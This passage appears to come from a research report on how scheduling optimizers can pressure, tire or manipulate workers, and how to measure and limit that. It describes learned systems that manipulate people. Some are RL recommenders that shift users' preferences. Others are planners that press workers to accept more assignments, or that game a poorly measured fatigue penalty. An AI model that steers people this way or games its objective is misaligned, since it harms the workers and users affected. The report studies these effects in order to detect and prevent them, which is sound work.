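Workers may be unable to tell whether a fixed rule, a planner or a learned policy is directing them. A picker who receives heavier orders after a fast hour can't tell whether a program learned to send them or whether heavy orders happened to arrive. Interviews can show which pressures workers feel and how they respond, but the workers interviewed have usually seen neither the objective nor the training data. Amazon's leaked plans, as reported, don't describe a training process either. None of these sources shows that an RL system has learned to wear workers down, but they don't rule it out, because a firm with such a system might not know what it had learned and would have little reason to publish it.

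Surveys have a related weakness, because workers may not know that software sets their pace. In the EU survey mentioned at the beginning, only 5% of workers said that a digital system sets their working speed. A picker who watches a countdown after every scan would probably say so, but one whose target rises with the average might not, because a manager announces the target and nobody mentions the formula. The true share of workers whose pace depends on software could therefore be higher.

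Researchers who spend a long time with workers can learn more about how they adapt. EunJeong Cheon's *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) draws on two years of ethnographic research with workers at Amazon fulfillment centers. It examines how they respond to managers' interventions, productivity rates and tracking systems. Cheon interprets their small acts of resistance as "work games", in which people find ways to trick the system while continuing to work within it. Such research can't establish how common a tactic is across the company, but it shows that a scheduler's logs may be misleading, because workers who know what the software measures can change the measurement without changing the work.

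The idea of work games comes largely from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine factory in the 1970s and described the experience in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Operators there competed to beat the quota for each job, which made dull work more interesting and increased the firm's output. But they had an unwritten rule against reporting more than 140% of the quota, because they expected management would then raise the quota.

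That ceiling protected operators from the ratchet, but it depended on them knowing the quota, controlling what they reported and trusting each other to stop at the same point. A warehouse worker whose scanner records every item can't hold finished work back for the next day. The speed game that van Sparrentak saw at the automated German site also differs in purpose from the game in Burawoy's factory. Amazon provides the German game, and the fastest worker wins.

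## How to measure the pressure an optimizer puts on workers

To measure the pressure an optimizer puts on workers, a researcher has to compare their state under the optimizer with a baseline, which is what their state would have been under another way of assigning the same work. Interviews and leaked plans can show that people feel hurried, but they seldom show how much of the hurry the software caused. Suppose a crew's pace rises from 100 to 108 items an hour in the month after a warehouse installs a new scheduler. If the holiday season alone would have raised the pace to 105, the scheduler added only three of the eight items. The result depends heavily on which baseline the researcher picks.

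### Choosing a baseline

The old scheduling system is the easiest baseline to observe. It shows what changed on installation but hides any pressure that was already there.

A better main baseline is a rule that ignores how assignments affect people, such as giving each free worker a random task they can safely do. Order volume, staffing, quota and discipline stay the same, so any difference comes from how the software assigns tasks. But random assignment can also tire people, because it makes them walk farther, so a researcher should also check fatigue against a physical limit, as Amazon's Elderwand team did for the lower back.

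Another baseline is the same optimizer with a horizon of one step. Comparing the two shows how much of the effect comes from planning ahead.

A scheduler may also tire workers more only because it ships more orders. Krueger and colleagues handled a similar problem in their simulated news service by comparing how far readers' interests had shifted at equal levels of accuracy. In a warehouse, a researcher could run both systems at several order volumes and compare the crews' fatigue at the same output.

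### Estimating the change from logs

It would be better to know a new optimizer's effect on workers before anyone works under it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this for software that recommends content, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose, to infer a user's current preferences from that history. To test a new recommender, they let it pick items for a simulated user, had the network predict the user's choice, added that choice to the history and repeated the process.

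They then needed a standard for judging the predicted change. They define "safe shifts" as changes in preferences that the designers trust not to be especially harmful, and they flag a recommender for investigation if it moves people far from these. The two candidates are no change at all and the "natural" shift, which is how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. To measure the distance, they add up how much users value the items those users choose, first by their current preferences and then by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. A large gap means the system has changed users so that they like what it offers.

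The table shows the results for simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon RL with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon RL produced 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but users gained nothing from it when judged by their initial preferences. The network learned only from logs and underestimated the problem. It estimated the two negative values as 1.28 and 2.05, though it still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that RL would manipulate preferences, so the results show that the method can detect manipulation but not how common it is.

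The method applies to compliance almost unchanged. In the worked model, pressure raised acceptance from 70% to 90%. Out of 100 assignments, workers accepted 90, but they would have accepted only 70 if their willingness had developed without the pressure. The other 20 are the induced change, although using the acceptance rate to measure consent would count all 90.

Measuring fatigue needs more adjustment. All physical work tires people, so random assignment at the same volume is a better baseline than "no change". Researchers also have to infer fatigue from other data. Carroll and colleagues assume a known rule that links preferences to choices, and the equivalent here would link fatigue to scanner times. But workers could also be slow because the boxes are heavy or because they are deliberately holding back, and the online grocer's fatigue model shows how badly such a link can fail. Researchers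 can at least check their fatigue estimates against heart rates, which they can't do for preferences.

Logs from a single scheduling policy are weak evidence of how workers would react to a very different one. Estimates are more reliable if the firm has used several policies.

### Performative power over pace

A firm may be able to change its workers a great deal even if its present software does not. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this ability for digital platforms. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in a group of people by any of the actions open to it. For the pace of N workers, it can be written as

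P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E|vᵢ(f) − vᵢ(0)|

Here f is any assignment policy the firm could realistically adopt, vᵢ(f) is worker i's pace after, say, four weeks under that policy, and vᵢ(0) is the same worker's pace under the baseline. E is the average over chance variation.

Suppose three pickers each handle 100 items an hour under the baseline, and a new policy moves them to 106, 94 and 100. The average size of these changes is four items an hour, so the firm's performative power over pace is at least four, even though the average pace is still 100. The measure ignores direction, so it should be reported with the average change in pace, which shows whether the pickers sped up or slowed down overall.

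No one can observe the same picker under both policies at once, so a trial can only estimate the difference between group averages. That difference is never larger than the average individual change. A trial also covers only some of the policies the firm could adopt. For both reasons, its result is a lower bound on performative power.

The measure, P, limits how much an optimizer can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that optimizes for people as they are with one that also accounts for how its choices will change them. They prove that the second firm's loss can be lower by at most 4LP, where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the people. If P is two items an hour and each item changes the loss by at most one unit, steering can reduce the loss by at most eight units. The proof concerns prediction errors, though they note that the distinction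 between learning and steering also applies to other objectives. P must also cover everything about workers that affects the loss, so a firm with little power over their pace could still gain by changing their compliance.

In the market model in "Performative Power", a firm's performative power falls when people have good alternatives and is greatest when the firm is a monopolist that can tailor its decisions to each person. If the same holds for work, a scheduler has the most power over workers when it tailors tasks to each of them and their town has only one large employer.

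In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that provides a lower bound of this kind. They randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm, and separately gave some cases a suggested completion date. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4. The effect of the dates is the better measure of influence on people, because a different list also changes which cases an analyst has to finish. However, it doesn't show whether the analysts worked harder or just did the dated cases first.

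Outsiders can sometimes measure performative power without the firm's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average. Ride-hailing drivers could perhaps install a similar tool to change how their phones display offers. Warehouse pickers use the company's scanners, so a similar test there needs the company's cooperation.

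### A trial across sites and weeks

With that cooperation, researchers could randomly assign the scheduling policy itself. The whole crew in a building should work under one policy at a time and switch between policies at random, as Lyft's regions did. Pickers in the same building share the same orders, so if only half the crew worked under the new policy and it gave them the light items, the other half would get the heavy ones, and the comparison would exaggerate the new policy's benefit.

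*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) works out how often a trial should switch between policies when one period's policy still affects later periods. Switching too often leaves few periods free of the previous policy's effects, while switching too rarely leaves few independent comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, the best design divides the trial into blocks and flips a fair coin to choose the policy for each. Each block is as long as the carry-over effect lasts, except the first and last, which are twice as long. If the effect lasts two periods and the trial has 12, the coin flips come before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. The effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform typically fades within an hour or two, but fatigue from a hard week can last for days, so a trial that measures fatigue needs longer blocks.

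A simple version for a warehouse uses two-week blocks and ignores the first week of each. Using several sites makes the trial shorter. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Amazon researchers, proposes a design in which the same share of units is under the new policy at any time and every unit spends the same number of periods under it. In tests on items in an online shop, this gave more precise estimates than designs without that balance. The design assumes that units don't affect each other, so sites that exchange orders should switch together. *Minimax Optimal Design with Spillover and Carryover Effects* (2025) gives an alternative that allows for effects between units and effects that carry over from one period to the next.

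The number of shifts needed depends on how much pace varies for other reasons. Let σ be the standard deviation of a crew's average pace from shift to shift, and δ the change to detect. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of shifts under each policy is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

If σ is 10% of average pace after adjustment for site, season and type of product, the trial needs 63 shifts under each policy, or 126 in total, to detect a 5% change.

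That figure holds only if shifts are independent, but shifts in the same week share weather, staff and promotions. With five counted shifts in each block and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, to 138 counted shifts, or 28 blocks, under each policy. One site with one crew would need more than two years to run all 56 blocks. Ten sites could do it in 12 weeks by running three blocks under each policy at every site, for a total of 600 shifts, 300 of them counted.

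The number of blocks the trial needs depends heavily on the assumed variation, σ. It would need 14 blocks if σ were 5% and 126 if σ were 15%. A firm can calculate its own σ from old scanner logs before starting the trial.

Pace alone would miss much of what the policy does, so the trial should record several outcomes.

| Outcome | How to record it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Time from reaching an item to scanning it | People may hold back if they expect higher targets |
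| Breaks | Break records and gaps between scans | A gap may be a wait for a robot |
| Exertion | Heart rate, or a rating at the end of the shift | Heat and fitness also affect heart rate |
| Compliance | Refused tasks and managers' overrides | The rate also falls if refusing gets harder |
| Resignations | Payroll records | People may quit weeks later, under the other policy |
| Injuries | Injury records and reports of pain | Recorded injuries are rare |

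Items per hour would be a misleading measure of pace because it also rises when a policy cuts walking and waiting, as Smit's time-only policy did. Researchers should also record queue length. In the experiment in *What's in a Queue?* (2026), every worker received jobs on the same schedule, and people worked faster and chose preferred jobs more often as their workload grew. A policy that lets orders pile up could have the same effect.

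Workers should know that a trial is under way, but not which policy is running, because their beliefs about the policy may affect their productivity. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse on how pickers respond to being assigned tasks by an algorithm or a person. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, pickers who got their tasks from the algorithm were about 16% to 18% more efficient, which the researchers attribute to a belief that the algorithm was fairer. That difference is more than three times the 5% change the trial is meant to detect.

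The carry-over may also last longer than the one week the trial ignores. Suppose that after each switch, fatigue moves half of the remaining way to its new long-run level every week. If the policies alternated strictly every two weeks, the difference in fatigue during the counted weeks would be about 42% of the long-run difference. Bojinov and colleagues propose estimating the length of the carry-over with a series of experiments. Keeping a few sites on one policy throughout would also help, and would give resentment and resignations time to appear.

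### The frozen-worker test

A trial can show that a policy tires workers, but not whether the optimizer chose its assignments because of their effect on workers. An engineer can test this by copying the model that the system plans or trains with, and changing the copy so that each worker's fatigue, pace and compliance follow the path they would take under the baseline, whatever the system assigns. The engineer then replans or retrains in the copy with the same objective and compares the new assignments with the original ones.

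The frozen version can still respond to a tired worker, because the baseline path includes tiredness, but it can't gain by making anyone more or less tired. If its assignments differ from the original system's, the original's assignments depended on its own influence on workers. Permanently training a system this way would give it a form of path-specific objective, which limits the optimizer rather than measuring it.

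In the worked model, the baseline is a fresh worker who stays at a normal pace and accepts 70% of assignments.

| Decision | Original plan | Plan with worker state frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, planning one week ahead | Fast | Fast |
| Pace, planning 13 weeks ahead | Normal for 12 weeks, then fast | Fast throughout |
| Pressure to accept, planning 13 weeks ahead | Yes | No |

The one-week planner wears the worker out, but its plan doesn't change because that harm is a side effect. Both 13-week plans change, one because the planner had been sparing the worker from fatigue, and the other because it had been applying pressure to raise later acceptance. A changed plan is therefore evidence that the planner had an incentive to change the worker, but not that it did harm.

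Learned policies make the comparison noisier, because two training runs with the same settings can produce different assignments. If ordinary runs differ from each other in 8% of assignments, a 9% difference between an ordinary and a frozen run is little evidence that freezing had an effect. Krueger and colleagues handled this in their news simulation by running 20 trials with and without the outer loop, using the same random seeds for both. An engineer could do the same with the ordinary and frozen versions.

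The test also requires a good model of workers. If the original model leaves out fatigue, freezing fatigue changes nothing. If the system learned directly from live work, the engineer must first build a worker model from logs, as Carroll and colleagues did for users. In a system like Lyft's, the engineer must also recalculate the estimates of future earnings, because the old ones already include any influence on drivers. And if managers copy whichever version produces the most output, the test will miss the resulting pressure because it comes from outside the software.

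The Alibaba packing experiment came close to a live version of this comparison, because only the new software accounted for packers departing from its instructions. But Sun and colleagues designed the software to predict packers' behavior, not to change it, so the experiment measured the value of adapting to workers rather than the value of putting pressure on them.

### Monitoring, gaming and rare injuries

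Measuring pressure on workers can add to it, since monitored workers report slightly more stress. The trial can limit this by using scanner logs the firm already keeps and asking a small rotating sample of volunteers to rate their exertion. Researchers need only crew averages, so managers never have to see anyone's heart rate. Monitoring shouldn't bias the comparison much if it is the same under both policies, but it still burdens workers.

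A survey is less intrusive but provides weaker evidence. In *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) asked 464 Indian gig workers about algorithmic control, their well-being and their performance, and used machine learning to adjust for differences such as experience and platform. They found that supportive management practices were less closely linked to performance where control was moderate than where it was weak or strong. Without random assignment, they couldn't rule out that platforms with different levels of control attract different kinds of people in ways the survey didn't measure, a limitation they acknowledge.

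Firms, workers and managers all have some reason to distort the measurements. A firm could run a gentler version of its scheduler during the trial, so an outside auditor should choose the dates and compare the software and its logs with those from the months before. Workers may slow down if they expect the results to set their next target, so the firm should agree not to use trial data for targets or discipline. Managers may hide hours, as some apparently did at Amazon. Recording exertion and breaks along with pace also helps, because several measures are harder to fake consistently than one. If the firm later rewards its scheduler for a low exertion score, that score will no longer be an independent check.

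Injuries are the hardest outcome to measure. If each of the ten crews had 100 full-time workers, there would be about 15 injuries in the whole trial at Amazon's 2024 warehouse rate of 6.2 per 100 workers a year. Detecting even a doubling would require more than 70 injuries in total. Detecting a 5% change would require about 6,300 injuries under each policy, which means roughly 100,000 people working under each for a year.

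The effect could be smaller still. If Elderwand's estimate of the added risk per 100 items is a relative increase, picking 5% faster than the robotic sites' average would raise the risk by about 1%. That increase is far too small for any feasible trial to detect, though across a very large workforce it would still cause hundreds of extra injuries a year. The trial can instead measure how the policy changes pace and physical strain, and researchers can combine that result with separate, longer studies of how strain leads to injury.

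## Limits built into the optimizer

If a trial shows that a scheduler tires people or wears down their willingness to refuse, the firm can change the scheduler. It can penalize the software for the harm, rule out plans that cause too much of it, stop rewarding gains that come from changing people, or add an outside check that training can't alter. Each of these can fail, and some that work well for preserving workers' willingness to refuse make fatigue worse.

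### Putting a price on fatigue

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Towards Human-Centric Manufacturing* (You, Ji and Wei) does this for a planner that divides assembly work between people and robots. The planner's reward penalizes unsustainable physical exertion as well as long completion times. In the worked model, such a penalty kept the worker fresh only if it was larger than the gain from the fast pace.

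*Minimising Ergonomic Impact in Automated Workspaces through Reinforcement Learning* (García-Flores, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on the exact penalty. The researchers, at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, propose to track workers' condition with cameras that capture their movements, but their example uses a simulated log. In each quarter-hour, a worker is in the usual state, is fatigued, is injured or has just had a near miss, and the software chooses work or rest. A quarter-hour of normal work earns 10 units. A fatigued worker who carries on has a 1.8% chance of injury in each quarter-hour, compared with 0.01% in the usual state. Rest restores the worker completely.

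When the reward for working while fatigued was −2, the best policy was to rest. At 9 it was to keep working, and at 11 it was also to keep working after a near miss. García-Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the right values are not obvious. Solving the model from its published figures puts the switch from resting to working at about 9.1, so a small error in the reward near that point determines whether a tired person gets a break.

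The published rewards also subtract 10 units for an injury to a worker in the usual state but nothing for an injury to a fatigued worker, who is far more likely to get hurt. If the reward for continuing to work while fatigued were 11, rest would become the best choice again only if the penalty for injury to a fatigued worker exceeded about 100 units, the reward for ten quarter-hours of normal work.

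A penalty of the right size still fails if it applies to the wrong measure. Wu and colleagues note that a cost function for fatigue and trust requires detailed task analysis and workers' own ratings. Suppose a firm skips both and estimates fatigue from the weight a picker lifts. The scheduler can then lower its penalty by assigning 300 light items an hour instead of 200 heavier ones, even though the picker's wrists make 50% more movements. The fatigue model that failed at the online grocer also measured strain poorly.

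Penalties set in advance also did badly in the simulation of Amazon's tote stations. Sengupta and colleagues compared their method with two other trained policies, one using fixed penalties and the other fixed weights. Random assignment exceeded the queue limit at human stations by 33, the fixed-penalty policy by 217, and the fixed-weight policy by 495, although both policies emptied fewer totes than random assignment did. Other weights might have worked better, but the designers would have had to find them by trial and error.

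### Letting training find the price

Constrained optimization starts from the limit and lets training work out the price. Let π be the policy, R the total reward, C the total of the quantity to limit, such as strain or hours at a fast pace, and d the limit. The problem is

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average under π. The usual method combines the two parts into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

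L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ (lambda) is a price per unit of C. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it updates the price, with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(E[C] − d))

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

In the worked model, a limit on fast weeks can hold on average without holding for each crew. Suppose replacing a worker costs 10 units, so that a fast week yields 120 units and a normal week 100, and the firm allows an average of three fast weeks in every 12. If the penalty per fast week is below 20 units, the best policy makes all 12 weeks fast. If it is above 20, the best policy makes none of them fast. The penalty therefore hovers around 20 while training swings between the two policies. If a quarter of the resulting policies are fast throughout,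 the average is exactly three fast weeks and the limit is met, even though some crews get 12 fast weeks and the others get none.

Sengupta and colleagues call this error cancellation. They fix it by counting every overrun in full and every shortfall as zero, so a policy that stays under the limit can't offset one that exceeds it. They also suggest setting the limit a little tighter than necessary. Even then, a single policy that meets a limit on average can break it on a busy day or for a particular worker.

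The multipliers also show which limits reduce the firm's output. In the tote simulation, the multiplier for robot stations stayed near zero, while the limit on human stations had a positive multiplier and reduced throughput. From that multiplier, a manager could estimate how much the firm would gain by letting queues grow a little longer. The estimate helps in choosing a limit, but the manager can also see from it what the firm gives up by keeping that limit.

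### FALCON and the tired expert

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to work that an AI system shares with a human expert. Its program, FALCON, takes images one at a time and assigns each to either an AI classifier or the expert for labelling. FALCON earns a point for every correct label. Its state consists of the current image and the expert's cumulative workload, meaning the number of images the expert has already labelled in that session.

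The experts are simulated, and their accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls as the workload grows. On one set of images, it fell from a peak of 80–100% to 40–50%. The constraint sets both a lower and an upper limit on the expert's share of the images, with a multiplier for each. To leave the AI about 40% of the images, the researchers set the limits at 55% and 65%, so the expert labels between 110 and 130 images in a session of 200.

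The researchers measured accuracy at every possible division of the work and combined the results into one score out of 100. On four sets of images, FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On one of these sets, the researchers also trained every method separately for each of three patterns of fatigue.

| Expert's accuracy over the session | FALCON | Best earlier method |
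|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Declines gradually | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Declines rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 |

FALCON also kept its lead when the simulated expert's performance declined the way radiologists' had in earlier research. The radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lead to the way FALCON tracks fatigue, but the design of their simulation makes that explanation unlikely. The expert's accuracy depends only on how many images came before, not on which image it is or how long the expert has rested. Two methods that each send the expert 120 images in a session will, on average, get the same number of correct labels from the expert. Any difference between them must come from which images they leave to the AI, or from how evenly they divide the work across sessions.

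The limits are also a budget for the expert's time, not a health standard. When the program sends too few images, the lower limit pushes it to send more, even if the expert is exhausted. Because the limits almost fix the expert's workload, the experiment can't show how hard a program rewarded only for accuracy would work people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every image as equally tiring. With a similar cap on the number of items, a warehouse would treat a box of crisps and a pack of drinks as the same load.

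### Ruling out tasks in advance

Xue, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Safe reinforcement learning with online filtering for fatigue-predictive human-robot task planning*, object that reward penalties and Lagrangian methods can both still push people past the limit. Their planner for a simulated production line has to keep every worker's fatigue below a threshold at all times. Fatigue F runs from 0 to 1, and after t minutes of a task it becomes

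1 − (1 − F)e^(−kt)

where k depends on the worker and the task. Rest lowers it again. The planner estimates k from noisy fatigue readings during production, because the same person may tire faster after a bad night's sleep. It then predicts each worker's fatigue at the end of every available task and removes the tasks that would take someone over the threshold. The learned policy chooses only from the rest.

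Suppose the fatigue threshold is 0.6, a worker's fatigue is 0.5, and kt for the next task is 0.3. The task would raise the worker's fatigue to 0.63, so the planner removes it. But if the planner wrongly estimates kt at 0.2, it predicts 0.59 and allows the task. Xue and colleagues report that their method greatly reduced overwork and could adapt to new thresholds after training. Their simulated workers tired according to the same equation the planner used, so the tests show that the method can correct wrong estimates of k, but not that it can handle a wrong equation. The planner also received direct readings of fatigue, whereas a real firm would have to infer fatigue from heart rates or movement.

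An optimizer can keep every worker just below a fatigue threshold without ever exceeding it, so the threshold has to be a level that people can sustain every day.

### Removing the credit for changing people

Setting penalties or limits requires someone to decide how much change is acceptable. That is hard for changes in people's willingness to follow instructions, because acceptance rates don't show why people accept. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for such cases. It calls a part of the environment "delicate" if that part is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Its example is a person's political beliefs.

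An ordinary optimizer picks the action a that maximizes E[U(a, Z_a)], where U is the total reward and Z_a is the way the delicate state develops after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

E[U(a, Z₀)]

where Z₀ is the way the delicate state would have developed under some default behaviour. Everything else still follows from the action. The optimizer can still change the delicate state, but it earns no credit for any gain that results. This is the comparison behind the frozen-worker test, except that here it determines what the system learns.

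Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and earns only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the objective scores the short path as though the person were still in the way, which makes it worthless, so the agent takes the long path.

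A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked, because pushing would then earn −1 in total. But the harm in this example is obvious and easy to quantify. The path-specific objective also lets the agent respond to events it didn't plan. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

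In the worked model, an ordinary planner gains 220 units over 13 weeks by pressing a worker to accept assignments. If the objective holds acceptance at the level it would have had without pressure, the same plan loses 20 units, the initial loss from applying pressure, however long the planning horizon. If acceptance rises for another reason, such as better pay, the planner can still use the higher rate in its next plan.

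A drawback of the method is that the scheduler also gets no credit for winning workers' trust with good assignments. The designer must also separate a worker's general willingness from the worker's response to a particular offer. If the objective held both fixed, it would not favor reasonable offers over unreasonable ones. Farquhar and colleagues list this kind of separation among the practical difficulties, along with observing people's psychological state and the ethical choice of what to treat as delicate. They add that experiments alone can't identify effects that take more than one step, so a firm would need a simulation of its workers or further assumptions.

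They also tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as the delicate state. The method slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still drifted, as they did even when the service picked articles at random, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw.

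### Why fatigue needs a separate limit

Farquhar and colleagues conclude from this drift that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom damage it. Fatigue isn't stable, because ordinary work tires people whether or not the optimizer benefits from their being tired. An optimizer that gets no credit for changing fatigue has no incentive to prevent it. It would never schedule a rest, since rest lowers output now and raises it later only by making the worker less tired.

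Short horizons and fixed worker models have the same weakness. The table compares these designs in the worked model over 13 weeks, without replacement or injury charges. The output figures cover only the choice of pace.

| Scheduler | Pace | Output | Pressure to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 13 weeks ahead and counts every effect | Normal for 12 weeks, then fast | 1,330 | Yes |
| Looks one week ahead | Fast throughout | 1,210 | No |
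| Uses a fixed model of a fresh worker | Fast throughout | 1,210 | No |
| Gets no credit for changing fatigue or compliance | Fast throughout | 1,210 | No |
| Gets no credit for changing compliance | Normal for 12 weeks, then fast | 1,330 | No |
| Gets no credit for changing compliance and may not use the fast pace | Normal throughout | 1,300 | No |

The three designs that remove both incentives leave the worker worn out after the first week and lose the firm 120 units. The last design protects the worker on both counts and costs only the 30 units from the final sprint. It can be written as

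maximize E[U(π, W₀)] subject to F ≤ d for every worker

where W₀ is workers' willingness to accept assignments under the default and F is their actual fatigue. The limit must use actual fatigue, because fatigue held at its default level would never reach the limit. The limit matters even more if worn workers are cheap to replace.

The three weaker designs also differ in how they can fail on compliance. A short horizon removes the gain from pressuring workers only if that gain arrives after the horizon ends. A dispatch system that plans one day at a time could still profit in the afternoon from drivers it kept short of money in the morning. A path-specific objective removes that gain however soon it arrives. An optimizer with a fixed worker model can't plan around changes in workers' willingness, because the model doesn't include any, but the model is often wrong about the workers.

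According to *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), some recent scheduling methods for human-robot teams implicitly assume that people work the same way throughout. Others include physical and mental exertion, but at least one doesn't use data on how people's condition changes as they alternate between work and rest. None of these designs protects workers if managers copy whichever version produces the most output.

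### Limits outside the learner

A firm can guard against that selection with a separate program that checks every task before it reaches a worker. The program could delay a task that comes too soon, or withhold all tasks until a break is over. It works the same way whether a fixed rule, a planner or a learned policy assigned the task, and an auditor can understand it without studying how the optimizer was trained.

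An optimizer will still use whatever the check does not restrict. A cap of 800 items in an eight-hour shift allows 140 items an hour for the first four hours and 60 an hour for the last four. An hourly cap of 100 prevents that, but the scheduler could then assign heavier items. If the average item goes from two kilograms to three, the load at 100 items an hour rises from 200 to 300 kilograms an hour. A useful cap therefore has to limit physical strain as well as the number of items, and apply over short periods.

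Similarly, if a rule guarantees only 30 minutes of break per shift, the scheduler can place them in the first hour, when few orders are waiting and nobody is tired. Limiting the time worked without a break prevents this, although the pace between breaks can still rise. The check also has to be enforceable, and a company witness said it wasn't in Amazon's Elderwand pilot.

Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, review systems that move tasks to a robot when a worker's estimated fatigue passes a safe level and return them after the worker recovers. This relieves the worker without stopping production, but only for tasks that a robot can do.

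A right to refuse uses knowledge that the software and the people who set the caps don't have. A picker knows that their shoulder hurts today, and a manager can see that a crew is exhausted. In one system that Lagomarsino and colleagues describe, workers can reject tasks through an augmented-reality display, and repeated rejections make the planner less likely to give them those tasks again.

A scheduler could also use a record of refusals to identify workers who give in under pressure. An engineer can check for this by copying a worker's record, changing one refusal to an acceptance, and running the scheduler on both versions. If the version with the refusal gets fewer hours or worse shifts, the scheduler is penalizing people for refusing. It would be harmless for the scheduler to assign fewer tasks of the kind the worker refused. The check can't detect a manager who retaliates in person.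 The right to refuse also does little for a worker who can't afford to lose the shift.

A firm that sets its own caps can also raise them, which is one reason for quota laws. The table shows how each limit affects the three parts of worker state, along with the results of tests with people.

| Limit | Fatigue | Pace | Compliance | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Helps if the price and the measure are right | Slows it if the penalty exceeds the gain | Hard to price | Yes, at an online grocer, with no clear drop in fatigue |
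| Limit on an average | Holds overall but not for every worker | Same | Requires a measure of pressure | No, only with simulated people |
| Ruling out tasks in advance | Holds for each worker if predictions are right | Limits it only through fatigue | No direct effect | No, only with simulated workers |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the reason to prevent it | May raise it | Removes the gain from pressure | No, only in simulations |
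| Short horizon | Removes the reason to prevent later fatigue | May raise it | Removes gains that arrive after the horizon | No, not for effects on workers |
| Fixed worker model | Removes the reason to prevent it | May raise it | Removes planned gains from pressure | No, not for effects on workers |
| Capped pace | Helps if the cap also covers strain | Limits it directly | No direct effect | Only in Amazon's small pilot, where enforcement failed |
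| Guaranteed breaks | Help if the rule also sets their timing | May rise between breaks | No direct effect | Only in the same pilot |
| Right to refuse | Helps people who can afford to use it | Same | Protects it if refusing has no penalty | In use among Alibaba's packers and Amazon's managers, but without a comparison group that couldn't refuse |

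## Legal limits on quotas and automated management

Since 2021, governments in the United States, Europe and China have set limits on quotas or on management by software, and a firm can't lift these limits by itself.

### Quota laws in California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 701 (AB 701), in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. It defines a quota as a speed or amount of work that workers must reach within a set time or risk discipline. A quota may not stop workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety law. Employers must also give workers written notice of every quota and of the discipline for missing it.

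The rule on breaks allows a higher quota if people can work faster. At one item every 13.5 seconds, the average that Amazon's Elderwand team found at robotic sites, 2,400 items take nine hours of a ten-hour shift and leave an hour for breaks. A quota of 2,700 would leave none. But if the robots bring items faster and people learn to handle one every 12 seconds, 2,700 items also take nine hours, and the quota complies with the rule. Only the reference to safety law could then prohibit it, and safety law sets no maximum number of picks an hour.

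New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act has similar size thresholds and took effect on June 19, 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act Requires Covered Employers to Disclose Quotas* (2023). Employers must describe each quota in writing when they hire someone and within two business days of any change. They may not discipline workers for missing an undisclosed quota or one that leaves no time for breaks. A second New York law, in force since June 2025, requires large warehouses to assess jobs for the risk of strain injuries and to reduce that risk.

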